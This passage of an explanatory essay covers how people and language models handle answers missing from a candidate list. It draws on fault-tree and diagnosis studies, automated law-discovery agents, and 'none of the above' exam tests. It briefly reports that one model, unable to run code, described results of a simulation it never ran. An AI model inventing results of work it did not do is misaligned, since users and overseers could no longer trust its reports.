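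An alarm may matter less when proposals take little computing time. Murphy notes that calls to the language model take only a small part of the running time, and most of the rest is numerical fitting. A late alarm wastes experiments, which are usually the expensive part in a real laboratory. But asking for proposals every round gives more wrong laws a chance to fit the same few observations by luck. Yuh and colleagues' low errors on new conditions suggest that this did little damage in their tests. An alarm is essential for the drilling planner, because a geologist can't draw up a new theory after every hole.

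The choice of experiments affects detection at least as visibly, as the 36-hole grid showed. On 12 ChemBench reactions, Murphy's program had less than a third of the prediction error after 15 observations when it chose its own experiments than when it picked them at random. It looks for the conditions $a$ that maximise

$$V(a)=\sum_m p(m)\,\big(f_m(a)-\bar f(a)\big)^2,$$

where $f_m(a)$ is the prediction of law $m$, $p(m)$ is its weight and $\bar f(a)$ is the weighted average prediction.

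The formula rewards disagreement among the listed laws, so it gives no credit for testing something they all assume. If every law left out acidity, the program would have no reason to vary it and might never detect that it matters. *Playing ZendoWorld* reports a failure that fits this concern. The paper estimates how much each proposed scene would reduce uncertainty about the rule. By this measure, scenes that the Bayesian agent chose using its own hypotheses were worth almost nothing after about ten examples, and less than random scenes. The paper concludes that a poor set of hypotheses can misdirect the search for evidence, and that an agent should explore more randomly until its hypotheses become reliable.

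### Good predictions from a false mechanism

An alarm based on prediction errors can't detect a false law that predicts well. Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson named the problem in the title of a July 2026 preprint that Murphy cites, *Successful automatic model discovery can produce false mechanisms*. Several such laws appeared in the tests of these agents.

In one ChemBench reaction, Murphy's program found the true law but multiplied it by three extra factors, for a second reacting substance, the product and the acidity, and still passed with an error of 0.033. The acidity factor may reflect something real, since Yuh and colleagues say the benchmark's measurements include separate effects of temperature and acidity. The other two factors don't belong in the law. In another reaction, LLM-AutoSciLab passed with an error of 0.018 using a product of powers of all seven inputs, although the true law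 has only two. On the same reaction, Murphy's program chose a simpler equation with the wrong shape and failed. A chemist who wanted predictions would prefer LLM-AutoSciLab's equation, but it could mislead one who wanted to know which substances affect the reaction.

Murphy scores predictions instead of mechanisms, because different mechanisms can predict the same results even when someone intervenes in the system. Yuh and colleagues scored both. They counted a law as an exact match only if it was equivalent to the true one, and separately counted broader laws that included the true one as a special case, as a quadratic curve includes a straight line. On the altered laws of physics, LLM-AutoSciLab often chose a broader law that included the true one but never found an exact match. Yuh and colleagues' own program often found exact matches.

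Even when the correct model is on the list, it may not get the highest weight. Yuh and colleagues gave their program 12 candidate laws, one of them correct, and 20 observations. The correct law had the highest marginal likelihood in 184 of 217 runs, or 85%. When the language model chose by reading the data, it was right in 172. Choosing by marginal likelihood did much better than the language model on the statistical and ecological problems (17 of 27 runs against 5) but worse on the altered laws of physics (55 of 70 against 63).

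The gap between prediction and understanding is widest in the block game. *Playing ZendoWorld* reports these results for 22 hidden rules, with people playing only six of them:

| Player | Correct predictions about scenes | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent | 75.2% | 13.6% |
| Language model that reads the pictures directly | 56.7% | 44.5% |
| People | 53.9% | 73.3% |

The Bayesian agent made the most accurate predictions but won least often. Some of its accuracy may have come from predicting easy scenes, because each player designs the scenes it has to predict. A yes-or-no experiment is most informative when the player considers both answers equally likely, so a good experimenter should often be wrong. An agent that keeps building scenes like the ones it has already seen can predict accurately while learning little. On the six games that people played, the agent that read the pictures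 directly won 40%, so easier games don't explain the difference between it and the human players.

One agent in the same study had the advantage of a built-in language that can express 21 of the 22 rules. It won all 21 of those games and lost the one whose rule it could not express. Seven of the ten people who played that game found the rule.

Children in the box puzzle also succeeded without finding the rule. Of the 100 who took part, 66% opened all five boxes within five minutes, but only 15% could then pick the right key for boxes they hadn't seen. Qin and colleagues' model behaves similarly because its generator can assign keys to each box separately, without a general rule. Such a list of keys correctly predicts everything about the five boxes, so the lack of a general rule would show only with a sixth box.

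## Whether people and language models leave room for unlisted answers

The drilling planner's programmers gave it a hypothesis that its list is wrong. In Collins and Koechlin's model, people have something similar, but the researchers inferred this from key presses. Other psychologists have asked people directly how likely it is that the answer is missing from a list. Language models now propose the hypotheses in several research programs, and exam questions offer a rougher way to test whether they allow for a missing answer.

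### A fault tree with branches missing

Engineers use fault trees to lay out the ways a system can fail. A tree may end with a branch for "all other problems", which serves as a none-of-the-above state. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people attribute more failures to that branch when other branches are missing. Students looked at a tree of reasons why a car won't start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980).

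The full tree named six causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. Two other groups of students saw only three of the six. Every group read a warning that the named causes probably didn't cover everything. The researchers later repeated the task with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

Anyone who allowed fully for the missing branches would have moved all their probability to "other".

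| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" with full allowance | "Other" if people forget the missing branches | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 9.7% | 21.5% |

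In the first row, 39 percentage points should have moved to "other", but about 6 did. The fourth column shows the result of deleting the missing branches and scaling up the rest until they add to 100%, as Bayes' rule would on a shortened list. These values are close to the first group's answers. For the battery, the calculation predicts 43.2%, exactly the group's average.

On the same tree, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability and the students only 16%, although Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the difference is suggestive at best, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject moved too little probability but were more accurate than people who knew less.

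In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report in *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of the original paper, that splitting one branch into two made people consider that branch more important.

The "full allowance" figures come from other people's estimates, not from records of broken-down cars. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on the list, but not which answers are right. Slovic and colleagues review a better test of accuracy, in which people give a range that should contain an unknown quantity 98% of the time. The range works like a candidate list, with 2% reserved for values outside it. In experiments with many kinds of people and questions, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside the range, at least ten times the share reserved for them.

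### Support theory and unnamed diseases

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description $A$ has a support $s(A)$, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. People judge the probability that $A$ is true rather than $B$ as

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)} .$$

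If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are separate possibilities that together make up $H$, the theory assumes that

$$s(H)\le s(H_1\text{ or }H_2)\le s(H_1)+s(H_2).$$

Naming the specific cases that a vague possibility includes, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to make people judge it more probable. It may remind them of cases they had overlooked, or make them pay more attention to cases they already knew about.

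In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested whether 59 junior doctors at Stanford left room for unlisted diagnoses. The doctors considered the case of a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen, whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

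Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Doctors with the long list, which named three of those other possibilities, gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The odds against the first two diagnoses more than doubled, with no new information about the patient. In the theory's terms, if the first two diagnoses had a support of 5, naming three more raised the support for everything else from 5 to 11.

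The longer list also changed the ratio between the first two diagnoses. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, while ectopic pregnancy, which got the remainder, fell only from about 19% to 15%. A reverse Bayesian would have kept the ratio the same. These are averages over different doctors, so they don't show that any one doctor would have changed the ratio.

Leaving possibilities unnamed can also affect treatment. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a description of a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible, but one named only sinusitis as an example and the other added four more serious conditions. Among students who read the first version, 20% thought a brain scan was worthwhile, compared with 32% of those who read the second.

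In another test, 52 experienced physicians considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living one to ten years, or living longer. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% instead of 100%. Every group also overestimated its outcome compared with published figures.

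The problem disappeared when there were only two possible outcomes. Medical students put the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78% or, if asked the opposite question, his chance of dying at 21%. People therefore seem to neglect alternatives when one vague description covers several of them, and don't simply exaggerate the chance of whatever they are asked about.

### When naming examples has no effect, or the opposite one

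Unpacking doesn't always raise a probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004) that naming typical examples had no effect and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", as Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai explain in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. The named examples may replace the more common diseases people would otherwise have thought of.

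In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues also found that varied examples led to higher estimates overall than similar ones. For instance, the countries named in a trip to "Portugal, Ireland, Austria, or some other European country" are more spread out than those in a trip to Switzerland, Germany, Austria or some other country. In a pilot study, estimates for descriptions without examples fell between the two. A doctor who writes "none of the above, for instance a rare infection" could therefore make colleagues take the unlisted diseases less seriously.

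*A note on superadditive probability judgment* reports conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of outcomes add up to less than 100%, the reverse of the heart-attack result. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that unpacking raised people's estimates of the carbon emissions from travel but had no direct effect on switching from the plane to the train, so the effect of unpacking on the brain-scan decision may not extend to other decisions.

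Another explanation is that people start by giving each category an equal share and then adjust. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four earlier studies of this tendency with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the original findings, but with weaker effects. The equal share is 14% on a fault tree with seven branches and 25% on one with four. Someone who never noticed that three branches were missing might still give more to "other", so even the small allowances in the table may overstate how much people noticed.

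In all the studies, the probability people reserve for unlisted answers depends on the wording of the list. The direction of the effect differs between studies, so no simple correction, such as doubling the probability people give, would work in general.

### Exam questions without the right answer

Replacing the right answer to a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" tests whether the examinee can reject all the other options. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, did this with 28 language models and MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. They first used a language model to exclude unsuitable questions, such as one about unborn animals where "an embryo" becomes a reasonable answer once "a fetus" is removed.

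Accuracy generally fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong answer instead, the models' ranking was almost the same as on the original questions.

Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students showed a similar drop. Their average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer, a relative loss of about a third, much like Gemini's.

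The models' scores fell least in mathematics and most in subjects that require judgement. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, while its detailed results give 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate an answer and then check whether it is listed. In business ethics it has to compare the options with each other, and one of them will always look best, as model B did beside model A.

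Some of the drop may come from flawed questions. On a sample of 200, human reviewers and the language model agreed on whether a question was suitable only 72.4% of the time, so other flawed questions like the embryo one may have remained in the test. The option's wording also mattered. One small Llama model chose correctly 32% of the time when the option read "none of the above" but only 13% when it read "answer not found".

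Tam and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on questions with a "none of the above" option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The average of the two improved by about 10 points, so the model learned something useful, but it also became more likely to choose "none of the above" whether or not that was the right answer.

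### An "unknown" option that draws too many answers

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the option "Unknown" to questions that already included the right answer. Their main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which are small models but newer than those in the MMLU study. The table gives averages over the three.

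| Questions | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with it | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 79.3% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| Multiple-choice logic | 64.6% | 62.5% | 5.5% |
| Multiple-choice medicine | 91.4% | 88.9% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 85.1% | 84.8% | 1.9% |

The models chose "Unknown" most often on the true-or-false questions, although the multiple-choice logic questions were harder for them. They answered about a third of those harder questions wrongly but chose "Unknown" only 5.5% of the time. In the medical questions, the right diagnosis or treatment was always on the list, so the result, though reassuring, doesn't show whether the models would detect a missing one.

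Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" in the true-or-false questions with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". When the researchers removed the extra option and asked again, the models got about 66% of the questions they had abstained on right. When asked why they had abstained, they nearly always described the question as unanswerable.

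Ling and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. But in the same results, the abstentions also seem to reflect real difficulty. With the option present, the models were right on about 91% of the questions they answered, compared with 66% of the ones they had skipped. Since guessing would give 50%, they probably knew the answer to only about a third of the skipped questions.

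The abstentions may also have a more charitable explanation. The questions ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises, and in such puzzles the premises often don't determine which. An examinee given only two options can infer that this won't happen here, whereas a third option, whatever its label, suggests that it can. A Bayesian examinee would also raise its reserve from zero on seeing a third option, though hardly enough to justify choosing "Unknown" on 69% of the questions, as GPT-5.4-nano did in one of the two sets.

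### What a choice reveals about a probability

Suppose an examinee assigns probabilities of 35%, 20% and 15% to three listed answers and 30% to "none of the above". The best choice is the 35% answer, even if the 30% is perfectly calibrated. A second examinee who reserved nothing for "none of the above" might choose the same answer, and both would get the question wrong whenever the right answer was not listed. If the listed answers instead had probabilities of 24%, 23% and 23%, the same 30% would make "none of the above" the best choice.

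A test-taker's choice therefore shows only whether the probability they reserve for unlisted answers is larger than the probability they give the best listed answer. It doesn't show how much they reserve, or how often the right answer is actually unlisted when they reserve that much. A test-taker who reserves little may be well suited to ordinary exams, where the right answer is nearly always listed, and still score badly on a test where "none of the above" is always correct.

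Tam and colleagues came closer to measuring a probability by recording the probability GPT-4o mini gave to the option it chose. Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" made the questions much harder for the model, which got fewer than half of them right, but the probability it gave to its choice fell by only about 3 percentage points on average.

In a proper test, researchers would secretly remove the right answer from a known share of a large set of questions, and ask the model for the probability that each question's answer is unlisted. When the model gives 20%, the answer should be missing about one time in five. The probability should also rise when the listed hypotheses predict badly, and stay the same when only the wording of the list changes. A person or model can pass a multiple-choice test without meeting any of these conditions.

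### Updating on a list that grows

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did ask language models for numbers. They first checked whether the models' probabilities for future events were consistent, for example whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. If the probabilities differ, a bettor can buy the cheaper bet, sell the other and profit whatever happens. In separate chats, almost every model broke each consistency rule in more than half the scenarios. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. The doctors with the short and long lists also answered separately, and might have been more consistent if they had seen both.

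Next the models had to identify an invented protein from a list of eight, given its properties and the results of up to six experiments. Without step-by-step reasoning, they updated their probabilities badly. In one case, Gemma gave the leading protein 64% when the correct probability under Bayes' rule was 97%. With reasoning, Gemma also reached 97%. A harder version needed computer simulation, and when Gemini couldn't run code, it reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it could run code, its probabilities came close to the correct ones.

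The right protein was always one of the eight listed, so this is an M-closed problem. Good answers show that a model can do the calculation Bayes' rule requires, but not that it would notice if the right protein were missing from the list.

The other task was Twenty Questions, in which the model had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can list every animal, so the model kept a shorter list and removed some names and added others after each answer. It rated how well each animal fitted all the answers so far, and the researchers scaled these ratings to add up to 100%. Reasoning again helped a lot, and Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

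This procedure reserves no probability for animals the model hasn't listed. If ten animals fit the answers equally well, each gets 10%. If the model then lists ten more that fit as well, each of the twenty gets 5%, though the second ten had zero before. Each new animal gets full credit for fitting the earlier answers, which is fairly safe here because nobody can tailor a real animal to fit them the way the gambler's friend tailored a sequence of tosses. But the equal starting shares depend on how the model names animals. Listing five breeds of dog gives dogs five shares, much as splitting a branch of the fault tree made it seem more important.

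Filbry and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule for the same list, using the model's estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. If the target is a pangolin and is not on the list, both sets of probabilities still add up to 100% and can agree perfectly. Their other measure, the probability given to the target, would then be zero, but it can also be low when the pangolin is listed but the model updates badly.
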